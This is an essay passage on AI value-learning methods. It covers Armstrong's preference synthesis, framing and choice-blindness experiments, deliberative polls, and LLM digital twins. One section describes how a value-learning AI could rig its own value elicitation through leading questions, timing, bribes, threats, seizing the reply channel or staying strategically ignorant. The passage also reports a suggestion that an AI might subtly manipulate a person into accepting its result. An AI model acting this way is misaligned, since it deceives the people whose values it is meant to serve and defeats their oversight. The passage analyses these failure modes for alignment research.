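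The small dam wins easily. Now suppose Maria also thinks her view shouldn't count when lives are at stake, and holds this strongly enough to cancel the third preference. The totals become 6 for the large dam, 9.8 for the small dam and 5 for no dam, so the small dam still wins. Armstrong expects most conflicts to allow a compromise of this kind, so that small errors in the weights do little harm. But if nobody can build a small dam, the result depends on whether her view counts. Building no dam beats the large dam by 7 to 6 if it does, and loses by 5 to 6 if it doesn't.

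Armstrong is reluctant to discard even a weak preference. In *Synthesising divergent preferences*, he argues that most AI catastrophes involve goals that are too simple, and that a weak preference will rarely make much difference. A commenter replied with an example of a thousand weak preferences, each of which should be worth at most 1. One of them is defined incorrectly and is worth a million in a world full of paperclips, so the AI makes paperclips. Armstrong agreed that keeping every preference is not enough to make the AI safe.

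The common scale is also open to dispute. Armstrong measures each preference by the gap between the best and the worst that the person herself could do about it. Another commenter objected that two people who differed only in ability would then get different values. Armstrong replied that the gap is supposed to reflect how much someone can achieve, and that it would be huge for a person about to program an AI. His reply explains the rule, but not why Maria's skill at engineering should change what an AI wants for her.

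Some critics reject the whole format. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences fail to capture much of what human values mean, and that a utility function ignores the possibility that some values can't be measured on a common scale. Weighting lives at 6 and homes at 5 assumes that lives and homes can be. Armstrong defends utility functions by arguing that a complicated enough one can represent almost any pattern of preferences, and that anything else tends to drift. Someone who swaps chocolate mousse for cherry pie, and cherry pie for maple pie, may stop there only because she notices that her next swap would take her back to mousse, so what she ends up eating depends on the order of the offers.

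### Whether the question creates the answer

A reader called Avturchin asked whether one-step hypotheticals reveal hidden preferences or force people into a choice they then stick to. He could imagine giving a random answer about the Neanderthals and later finding reasons it was true.

Armstrong answered that he expected "a bit of both". The later rationalizing didn't worry him, because the AI doesn't actually ask the questions, so nobody has an answer to defend. He expected answers to unfamiliar questions to contradict one another more often than answers to ordinary ones do. But he didn't expect them to be random, and he thought the way they varied with wording and timing would be informative.

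When Armstrong ranked the Star Wars films, for example, he knew at once that *The Empire Strikes Back* was excellent and *The Phantom Menace* was terrible. He had no order for the films in between until he made one, and he thought he would have made a substantially different one in another mood.

This suggests a rough test, which is to vary the wording of the question and the hour at which Maria is asked. If she would grant the Neanderthals rights in nearly every case, the question has probably revealed something about her values. If she says yes to half the wordings and no to the other half, the AI would mostly be recording the effects of its own phrasing. Experiments would have to show how much wording changes real people's answers. Even complete agreement isn't proof, since all the wordings might share a misleading word, such as "tribe". Armstrong's method gives the AI a utility function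 whether or not her answers agree, so the AI would act on preferences that Maria formed in the few seconds after an imaginary email.

Another reader doubted that there were any preferences to reveal. He said he might prefer an apple to an orange today and an orange to an apple tomorrow, which seems to break the rule that swapping the options reverses the sign of J. Armstrong replied that this was a single preference that depended on circumstances. The reader accepted this as an improvement but still suspected that nothing in the mind really is a preference, and that people use the word for patterns in their behavior.

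### An AI that chooses its questions

An AI that learns its values by asking people already has some goals, and these may give it a reason to prefer one answer to another. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, lists ways it could get the answer it preferred. It could choose whom to ask, wait until that person was tired, or use ambiguous words or leading questions. It could also exploit people's different reactions to similar cases, such as the trolley problem's choices of diverting a train so that it kills one person and pushing someone in front of it. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten the person, or take over the channel and send itself the reply.

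Armstrong's example is an AI that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that cakes are what matters and a 50 per cent chance that deaths are. It also predicts that its programmers will say "cakes" if asked. If it asks, it will care only about cakes and bake one, for a score of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay undecided and cause three deaths, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The second score is higher, so it doesn't ask. If it could have baked three cakes or caused one death, it would have asked.

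Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics:

expected probability that cakes matter, after asking = probability that cakes matter now

An AI that obeys the rule and knows the programmers will say "cakes" must already be certain that cakes matter. It then expects a score of 1 whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant. The rule must also hold given any fact the AI might learn. Otherwise, an AI that didn't know which option was easier could still gain by not learning that the harder one was right.

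Armstrong didn't know how to build such an AI in general. He also described a simpler one, which receives compensation whenever its values change, so it expects neither to gain nor lose from the change. But this AI would give up anything it was going to value later for a tiny gain now. If it was due to learn on Monday that Maria loved the valley, it might flood the valley on Sunday to save a little on electricity.

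One-step hypotheticals remove part of the problem, because the definition covers every short question and leaves the AI no choice of wording. A real AI could examine only a sample of these questions, though, and it might choose the sample to get the result it wants. In the violin example, it could get a price of 8 by sampling only evening questions that include the word "handmade", or 3.5 by sampling only morning questions that leave the word out. The AI's makers would have to decide how it samples before it had any interest in the result.

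### Nothing to check the result against

The makers of a program meant to recognize pictures of cats can compare its answers with the right ones. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that a synthesis of someone's preferences has no ideal outcome to compare it with. Anyone who already knew what Maria wanted in every situation would have little need for the method.

He thinks this is more than a practical difficulty. In the discussion under *Synthesising divergent preferences*, he said he was entirely convinced that people have no "true" values to find. Even if we can examine someone's brain as well as her behaviour, different assumptions give different values, and we have only our own contradictory higher-order preferences for choosing between those assumptions. On this view, the violin has no correct price behind the ten answers, so the AI can only construct a reasonable one.

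The commenter who had objected to the scale thought it was too early to be so sure, because philosophers might still make progress. He preferred to keep options open, and would accept a method like Armstrong's only as a second best if time or competition forced a choice. Armstrong replied that progress can also show that a problem has no neat solution, as it did when Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. He agreed that some moral principles might be almost objectively better than others, but did not expect there to be a single best set.

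Waiting for the true answer is pointless if Armstrong is right, but if he is wrong, his AI could make Maria's present mistakes permanent. The method corrects her false beliefs about facts, but if she is cruel, it carries that cruelty into the utility function. Armstrong also admitted that the method doesn't capture everything people mean by moral improvement.

The makers could still look for signs of failure. Armstrong wants a synthesis that stays close to where the person started, and he would take it as a bad sign if a small change in the method led to disaster. In 2019 he gave the whole approach about a 10 per cent chance of working and a 95 per cent chance of producing ideas that would help other approaches.

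Asking Maria to approve the result may not be a useful check. Armstrong expects nearly everyone to reject an account of their preferences simply because a computer produced it, and he has no way to include this reaction in the synthesis. In his agenda, he suggests involving the person in the work so that she is more willing to accept the result. He also suggests that if the makers were confident the result was safe, they might want the AI to subtly manipulate her into agreeing. A reader asked why the AI shouldn't let people change the result instead, since anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less and have more reason to rebel.

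## Experiments on how real people answer questions about their values

Whether Armstrong's short questions would reveal Maria's values depends partly on how much their wording changes her answers. Psychologists have tested this effect on real people for more than forty years. Their results matter for every proposal that relies on a predicted reply, because an accurate model of Maria has to reproduce her mistakes. If the real Maria would approve the dam after reading about the people it will save, but reject it after reading about the people it won't, a model that predicts her perfectly will do the same.

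### The same programme in different words

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia about a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One group of 152 students could save 200 people for certain, or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. A second group of 155 had the same choice, described in terms of deaths instead of lives saved. Either 400 people would certainly die, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

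| Wording | Chose the certain option | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| How many will be saved | 72% | 28% |
| How many will die | 22% | 78% |

Each student saw only one version, so the results don't show which students would have answered the other version differently. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students (72 − 22 = 50 per cent) would have. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among physicians and university teachers.

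The makers of an AI would have the same problem with the dam. Suppose floods would otherwise kill 600 people. The dam would certainly save 200 of them, while an untested system of levees has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The makers can describe the dam to the modelled Maria as saving 200 people or as letting 400 die, and on these results their choice of wording could decide what gets built.

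The effect has been replicated, although it is smaller than it first seemed. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, tested thirteen psychological effects, including the one from the disease problem, with 6,344 people in 36 samples. They left out the word "Asian", which had described the disease in 1981, and replaced "the United States" with the respondents' own country. The effect appeared again and varied little between samples. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, puts the effect at between 53 and 67 per cent of its original size.

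Gaines also ran his own version in the autumn of 2020. He expected people to think more carefully about a disease when they were living through a pandemic, so he asked 1,000 Americans how their state should loosen its Covid restrictions. The two wordings produced a gap of only about 5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Most of the other pandemic studies he collected found an effect at least as large as the one in the 36 samples, so his small gap is weak evidence that people are less sensitive to wording when they take a question seriously. In his own survey, the gap was about 20 points among people who knew someone who had died of Covid. This is the opposite of what he expected, but the group had only 134 people, so it too could be chance.

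People who change their answers may not be making a mistake. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" could mean that at least 400 will die, so the two versions may describe different situations. Both descriptions are also incomplete, since the first mentions only the survivors and the second only the dead. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou tested 81 combinations of complete and incomplete descriptions and found that mismatched descriptions account for part of the effect.

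Incomplete descriptions don't explain the whole effect of wording. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, repeated the work with 1,697 people, and wording still affected the choices of the 477 who chose between fully described options. Giving Maria both numbers is therefore worthwhile, but her answer could still depend on how the AI asks.

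### Philosophers and accountants

Most of the proposals give Maria time and information so that her answer will depend less on accidents like these. In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* on people who should have been hard to sway, recruiting 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

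Each participant judged two versions of the trolley problem, Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order. In Switch, somebody diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a track where it kills one. In Push, somebody shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path, and in Drop, somebody pulls a lever that drops a person into its path through a trapdoor. Participants rated each version on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

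| Version | Average rating when it came first | Average rating when it came second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

People who had just condemned pushing the hiker tended to judge using the switch more harshly to match. The share who gave Switch and Push the same rating was 24 per cent when Switch came first and 45 per cent when it came second. In the dam example, Maria's verdict similarly depended on which of the two arguments she heard first.

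Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to reflect on arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, and the others spent 49. Reflection changed their opinions, since only 39 per cent of them rated the two cases alike, compared with 54 per cent of the others. But the order of the cases affected them as much as it affected the others.

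Philosophers were as sensitive to the order of the cases as other academics, including those who knew the trolley problem well and those who said they already had a stable opinion about it. Among the 99 specialists in ethics, the share who rated the two cases alike was 26 per cent when Switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second. The shift was smaller among the other philosophers, although that difference could be chance.

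The same people also answered versions of the disease problem. Among the philosophers, 79 per cent chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths, and 32 per cent did when they mentioned lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83 and 43 per cent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman said all this surprised them, but they were still inclined to believe that enough expertise would protect someone from such effects.

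Wording also affects people who are good with numbers. Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025), in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, gave the disease problem and a similar business problem to 259 certified public accountants and 648 students. Both groups changed their choices with the wording, and the accountants did no better on the business problem. Everyone also took a short test of whether people check an answer that comes to mind easily. Students who did well on it were more sensitive to wording than students who did badly.

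Ku's program would correct Maria's wants by her own higher-order standards, which requires those standards to be steadier than her judgments of particular cases. The evidence on this is mixed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's earlier study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), found that the order of the cases also affected which general principles philosophers accepted afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In that study, 62 per cent of philosophers accepted the doctrine after one order and 46 per cent after the other. In the 2015 study, the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, so order made no clear difference.

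The cases themselves still had some influence in 2015. After judging them, philosophers said whether harming one person to help several is morally better or worse when done face to face. Among those who had judged Drop, 32 per cent said face to face was better, compared with 22 per cent of those who had judged Push. A program that looked for Maria's standards might therefore find slightly different ones depending on what she had just read.

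A minute and a half of reflection made participants more likely to distinguish the two cases, whichever came first, but left the gap between the two orders about as wide as before. This result counts against the assumption that thinking naturally brings people's answers together, although the participants had much less time than the month that Maria's makers have in mind.

### Defending an answer one never gave

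In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey about moral principles and current issues in the news. They then used a magic trick to reverse two of the answers on the page and asked participants to explain what they now appeared to have said. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69 per cent missed at least one. Many argued clearly and coherently for the opposite of the view they had marked moments earlier.

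People can fail to notice when they are given an option they rejected, which researchers call choice blindness. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first demonstration, in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces in photographs. In three of fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants failed to notice at the time in 87 per cent of those rounds, and some explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that other researchers have since found choice blindness in a variety of domains. People may also come to like the rejected option more, at least for a few seconds.

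This result weakens one natural check on a predicted answer, which is to show it to the real Maria and ask her to justify it. She might defend the answer fluently even if the AI had predicted the opposite of what she would have said. But the result doesn't show that people have no moral opinions. Nearly a third of the people in the 2012 survey noticed both changes, and the others may have cared little about those particular questions.

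Leake's proposal depends even more on people recognizing their own opinions, because Maria has only her notes from earlier rounds. If an error in one round changed "the flood figures are doubtful" to "the flood figures are sound", the next Maria might accept the error and spend her week working from it, unless she could compare her notes with another Maria's.

### Imaginary and real mice

A modelled person usually answers a hypothetical question, and people may not do what they say they would do. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) asked roughly 200 people whether they would sacrifice one person to save five in various imaginary dilemmas. Later, participants faced a real decision about whether to let five mice receive an electric shock or divert it to a single mouse. The shock was fake, but the participants didn't know that.

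People's answers to the imaginary dilemmas did not predict what they did with the mice. People in a second, smaller group, who only imagined the mice, were twice as likely to leave the single mouse alone and let the five be shocked. According to a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, people faced with a real decision pay more attention to its outcome and less to absolute moral principles.

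The failure to predict could mean that the study was too small. Bostyn and Roets (2019) replied to critics in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* that the study had at least a 97 per cent chance of detecting a link as strong as the one they found in the group that only imagined the mice. But that link was weak, with a correlation of about 0.21, so people's answers to the dilemmas explained only about 4 per cent of the variation (0.21² ≈ 0.04) even in what they said about imaginary mice. The study could have missed a real link somewhat weaker than this.

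In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford pointed out that they had published similar comparisons since 2014, and that Bostyn and colleagues had changed both the victims and the harm. Someone's willingness to shock a mouse may reveal little about how she would treat her neighbours. But people's answers to the hypothetical dilemmas did predict some of what they thought and felt while making the real decision. Maria's answer to a hypothetical question might therefore show what would trouble her about the dam, even if it didn't show whether she would sign the contract.

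These results favour proposals in which the question seems real to the person answering, as it does in Leake's but not in Christiano's. The experiment can't show whether the real choice or the imagined one better expresses what someone values, because a person standing over a cage may finally understand what is at stake or may just be flustered. So the results don't clearly favour Kosoy's proposal, even though it relies on how people act.

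### Expecting to stay the same

Several proposals depend on Maria judging her future selves, or deciding how much of her present outlook the AI should make permanent. In *The end of history illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values and preferences had changed in the past ten years, some predicted how much these would change in the next ten, and some did both. At every age, people reported a lot of past change but expected relatively little in the future. They also offered too much money for future chances to enjoy things they currently liked.

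If people do underestimate how much they will change, Maria might be too willing to let an AI lock in her current values. But the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg argued that part of the paper rests on a statistical mistake. Berreby, in an article for Big Think, explains Ellenberg's objection with the example of someone who may be reasoning correctly when they expect to change a great deal but predict no change when asked about food, music, hobbies, friends and holidays one at a time.

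Suppose she has a 30 per cent chance of changing her mind about each of the five. Her best guess for each is that it will stay the same, so she predicts no changes. But on average 1.5 of the five will change (5 × 0.3), and the chance that at least one will is about 83 per cent (1 − 0.7⁵). People like her would report more past changes than they had predicted, even if they had judged every probability correctly.

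*The Psychologist* magazine asked a statistics blogger for a second opinion, and he writes in *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) that he found Ellenberg's criticisms valid. They don't apply to the part of the study about personality, which Berreby considers the only fair comparison of past with future. But the researchers still relied on people's memories, as Jarrett (2013) points out in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, so people may be underestimating their future changes or exaggerating their past ones. It would have been better to record people's predictions, wait ten years and measure the change.

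The dispute matters most to proposals that, like Armstrong's, treat large changes as a warning. If people's memories are roughly right, they change more in an ordinary decade than they expect, so a result that surprises Maria need not be bad. This problem affects ARC's chain of delegates less, because Maria only has to judge who she might be tomorrow.

### A weekend of organized discussion

The philosophers in 2015 reflected alone and briefly. A deliberative poll gives people much more help, bringing a random sample together to discuss political issues with trained, neutral moderators. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues describe a large one, America in One Room, in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*. It lasted a long weekend and covered immigration, healthcare, the economy and taxes, the environment, and foreign policy. Dennis, Fishkin and colleagues report in *How Polarized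 is America . . . Really?* that 523 registered voters from 47 states took part, while a control group of 844 answered the same questions without attending.

Before the weekend, Republicans and Democrats were far apart on 26 of the 49 proposals in the questionnaire. Afterwards, they were closer on 22 of the 26, and significantly closer on 19. The organizers later wrote in the magazine Persuasion that all 26 showed a significant narrowing, so the size of the effect depends on the counting method. The participants also became much less hostile to the other party. Larry Diamond, one of the organizers, described conservative professionals talking with homeless people, and said attitudes shifted as participants learned how a policy would affect others in the room.

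This is the most encouraging evidence for proposals that rely on reflection. Yudkowsky wanted to know what people would want if they had "grown up farther together", and even a few days together brought opponents closer. The control group makes it unlikely that events in the news caused the change. But the organizers chose the issues, the proposals and the moderators, and everyone attended the same event. To test whether other groups would move toward the same conclusion, the organizers would have needed to hold several separate weekends with different materials, or with the same arguments in different orders.

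It is also uncertain how long the changes lasted. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again about a year later and found significant differences in how they intended to vote. The organizers say that participants voted in the 2020 presidential election in line with the policy views they held after the weekend. But PolicyEd (2022), in teaching material about the experiment, asks students why the participants went back to their old views, though it also says they were more likely to engage in civil society in the long run. Participants could have kept voting differently while going back to their old opinions on many particular policies. If Maria also went back to her old opinion of the dam, the AI would get one answer on the Monday after the discussion and another a year later, and its makers would have to decide which one counts.

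### Asking which value is wiser

Deliberative polls still ask people what they favour. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), propose collecting a different kind of judgment. Their process, Moral Graph Elicitation, gathers values from many people and records each one on a card. Participants then compare two cards and say which value is wiser in a particular context. Each judgment has the form

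(context, card 1, card 2)

where card 2 is the wiser one. All these judgments together form a network that the study calls a moral graph, and the study proposes it as something to align an AI to.

Suppose the context is a town that could save lives by making some residents move. The value on one card is to prevent as many deaths as possible. The value on another is to find out what the residents could accept, and to protect as many lives as that allows. Even if Maria has thought only about deaths until now, she may judge the second card wiser. Asking which card is wiser lets her say that somebody else's view is better than her own, whereas asking about her preferences would record only her present view.

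Maria's answer is close to a higher-order preference, which Ku's program would have to find in her brain. It is also a small judgment, like choosing the next delegate in ARC's chain, and she can make it without imagining a thousand years of thought. Klingefjord and colleagues want the most powerful models to follow such a graph because they think AI systems that only obey their operators would wage wars and create addictive products when told to.

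Comparing values avoids some of the problems with preferences but introduces others. Because "wiser" is a flattering word, people may choose the card that sounds more thoughtful. The wording and order of the cards may also affect their answers. The graph can also imply a ranking that nobody has endorsed. If Maria judges B wiser than A, and her neighbour judges C wiser than B, the graph ranks C above A, although Maria might find C appalling. If a third person judges A wiser than C, the judgments form a cycle and none of the three values ranks highest. An AI's makers would need to check how often people who accept each step also accept the conclusion.

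### Which mistakes thinking can fix

People avoid some errors once they see the consequences. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to choose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000, and also between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73 per cent of people, and the opposite pair by only 3 per cent. Combined, the popular choices give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When 86 other people saw these combined outcomes, all of them chose the better pair.

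An AI could fix mistakes of this kind by doing Maria's sums for her. The disease problem is different because both programmes save 200 people on average, and it is not a mistake to prefer either certainty or the gamble. If Maria sees both wordings, she can discover that her two answers are inconsistent, but not which one to keep.

Researchers don't yet agree on how to tell which choices are mistakes. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on choices involving risk. One tests for specific misunderstandings, and another measures how confident people are in their choices. The third checks whether people behave the same way on a related problem where that behaviour is clearly a mistake. The methods identified different choices as improvable and led to different conclusions about people's legitimate attitudes to risk. An AI that corrected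 Maria's answers would get different results depending on which method its makers chose.

Thinking and information have some effect on people's answers. Showing people the totals removed the error about money, complete descriptions reduced the effect of wording, and a weekend of discussion brought political opponents closer. But order still affected answers to the trolley problem after training and a short period of reflection, and wording still affected the answers of philosophers and accountants. None of these studies tested whether longer reflection would protect people from choice blindness or bring their imagined choices closer to their real ones.

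None of the studies comes near the years of reflection that some of the proposals assume. The longest period of organized thinking was a long weekend, with another survey a year later. The study of the end of history illusion covers decades, but only through people's memories and predictions of ordinary life, not careful reflection. To learn whether long reflection leads to the same conclusions from different starting points, researchers would have to randomly assign similar people to hear the same arguments in different orders and keep them thinking for years. Even then, they would be comparing different people, because nobody can put the real Maria through the same decade twice. An AI could do that with a modelled Maria, but its makers would have no record of a real person's decade of reflection to check the model against.

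## Language models that answer as particular people

A digital twin is a language model given data about one person, such as a long interview, and told to answer as that person would. It is the nearest existing thing to the modelled person in the proposals. Its makers describe the person in the prompt, so they don't have to find her inside the model. Researchers can check whether a twin gives the same answers the person gives today, but nobody can check the conclusions a modelled Maria reaches after a decade of reflection.

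According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a twin only has to be close enough to its original to be useful. That standard may work for market research, but Maria's answer would decide whether the valley floods.

### A thousand people and their interviews

The best-known test is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited a sample of 1,052 Americans that roughly matched the country in age, race, region, education and politics. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours, following a script from an existing sociology project, which included "Tell me the story of your life", and adding its own follow-up questions. To create a twin, the researchers put the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

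The participants and their twins then took the same tests. These were 177 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' attitudes and circumstances, a personality questionnaire, five economic games and five published experiments. Two weeks later the participants took them all again. People don't always repeat their own answers, so Park and colleagues scored each twin against its original's consistency:

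normalized accuracy = share of her answers the twin matches / share she repeats herself

On the General Social Survey, the twins matched 68.85 per cent of the participants' answers, and the participants repeated 81.25 per cent of their own. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the twins a score of 0.85. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 0.71. In the experiments, the participants and the interview twins reproduced the same four of the five published effects.

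In a later revision, Park and colleagues reran the twins with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. They also reported how well the most common answer to each question predicts each person's answer.

| Prediction | Share of answers matched |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
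| The person herself, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview twins score 0.87 by the earlier formula (69.4/79.5). This overstates how much they capture about each person, because always predicting the most common answer scores 0.75 without using any information about anyone. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency a twin closes. Twins built from the interview close half of it (10.1 of 20.2 points), and twins built from both the interview and survey answers close two-thirds.

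Some of this knowledge comes directly from the transcript. The interviews contain the answers to about 10% of the questions and give the model a basis for inferring the answers to about another 40%. If someone mentions that she is a full-time student, for example, the model can guess that she has no supervisor at work. For the remaining half or so, the model has to rely mainly on what people in general are like.

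The twins did worse at predicting what people did with money. In the economic games, predicting the average choice for everyone gave an average error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The interview twins also had an error of 0.28, and adding survey answers raised it to 0.29, while the participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. A model the researchers trained further on the participants' responses reduced the error to 0.24, but only by giving nearly everyone the same answer. So a twin that describes Maria's values well may still be poor at predicting what she would give up for them.

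### Right about the valley, wrong about Maria

Park and colleagues restrict access to individual participants' answers because the interviews are private. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who each spent about two and a half hours answering 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and opinions. The researchers made a "twin" of each person by putting most of that person's answers in a language model's prompt, then tested the twin on the rest.

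The twins' accuracy was 71.7 per cent, compared with 81.7 per cent for people repeating their own answers. The ratio of the two is the normalized score, 0.88. Random answers were 59.2 per cent accurate because the measure gives partial credit for near misses. The twins scored 12.5 points above random answers, which is 56 per cent of the 22.5-point gap between random answers and human consistency.

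In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people back for 19 new studies and asked their twins the same questions. They compared the two on 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring by algorithm and willingness to share news articles.

| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
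| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 of her answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale. Correlation measures whether people who answer higher than others have twins who answer higher than other twins. It is 1 if the people's and twins' answers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 if they are unrelated. The 500 answers hardly improved accuracy over the 14 demographic facts. They improved correlation more, but a correlation of 0.2 explains only about 4 per cent of the differences between people.

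An invented example shows how accuracy can be high when correlation is low. Four residents rate how safe they feel in the valley from 1 to 7, and two companies build twins of them.

| | Real answer | First company's twin | Second company's twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Her neighbour | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| The hydrologist | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Maria's sister | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 2 |
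| Accuracy | | 83% | 50% |
| Correlation | | 0 | 1 |

The first company's twins give the same four answers as the residents, but in a different order. A survey of these twins would get the valley's average and spread of opinion exactly right, and no twin is more than one point out. But their answers don't show who feels safer than whom. The second company's twins rank everyone correctly, but their answers are all three points too low. The company could discover this error by asking a few real residents, then correct it by adding three to every answer. Adding the same number to every answer wouldn't fix the first company's twins, because their order would still be wrong.

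The same thing happens with actual digital twins. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reanalysed twelve of the tasks that Toubia and colleagues had used. In one, based on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, the wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94, so the twins reproduced the effect but somewhat exaggerated it. But among people who had seen the same wording, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was only 0.003. The median correlation across the tasks was 0.028. The highest, 0.26, was in a task where the twins got the direction of the average effect wrong.

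In 2024, Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but Peng and colleagues point out that these compare one person's answers across many questions. If nearly everyone in the valley likes clean water and dislikes floods, a twin that reproduces these shared preferences will correlate well with Maria across questions, and equally well with her neighbour.

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best correlation, 0.232, from the older GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. Wang and colleagues tested how well six models predict how hostile Americans think the opposing party is, a task where knowing someone's own party should help. GPT-5.4 did best, with an average correlation of 0.222.

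The rerun with Opus 5.5 is more encouraging. Twins given both interviews and survey answers agreed with the people they represented 73 per cent of the time, and with a model given no personal information 64 per cent of the time. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins were closer to the model with no personal information than to the people. The newer model may explain some of this difference, but the rerun's questions were also easier in one respect, because a person's attitudes in one survey are a good guide to their attitudes in another.

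People with unusual views are probably the hardest to imitate. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had four older models read people's Facebook posts and fill in a personality questionnaire on their behalf. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions. The predictions were better for people near the middle of each scale than for people at the ends. An AI could therefore make Maria's neighbour, who leads the campaign against the dam, sound more moderate than he is.

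### Reading a person from a model's activations

A twin shows what a model does when someone tells it whom to imitate, but proposals like Kosoy's require the AI to find a person it already represents. Researchers have studied a simpler case, how a language model represents the user it is talking to.

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained linear probes on a version of Llama 2. Each probe is a simple classifier that reads one attribute from the model's activations. The probes identified the user's age, gender, education and social class in invented conversations with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy.

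That looks like strong evidence that the model represents its user, but *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) also describes a classifier trained on the same task without access to the model, using only which words and short runs of letters occurred in each conversation.

| Attribute | Probe reading the model | Classifier reading only the words |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
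| Social class | 97% | 96% |

The probes may have recovered only what was already obvious from the text. The model could still have a representation of its user, but to find out, researchers would need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal who the user is.

A probe may detect real information that the model doesn't use. In one experiment in *It's How You Ask* (2026), requests to a small Llama model ended with a man's or a woman's name. A probe could identify the gender of the name about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, but the names had no effect on the model's replies.

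*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a more direct method, which traces the neurons behind a particular inference and can help show how the model reaches it. In one example, a user says that they like the gym and lifting heavy weights, and the model has to fill in their gender in a Wikipedia-style form. But guessing someone's gender from their hobbies is very different from inferring what Maria wants for the valley.

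Suppose the makers want to know why Maria's twin approved the dam. It may have done so because of the flood deaths, or because the prompt called the engineers "independent". In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, tested whether reading activations helps answer such questions. For *Would This Change Your Answer?*, they built an automated system that looked for unexpected behaviour in language models, then edited the prompts and sampled 30 responses to each version to see whether the behaviour changed.

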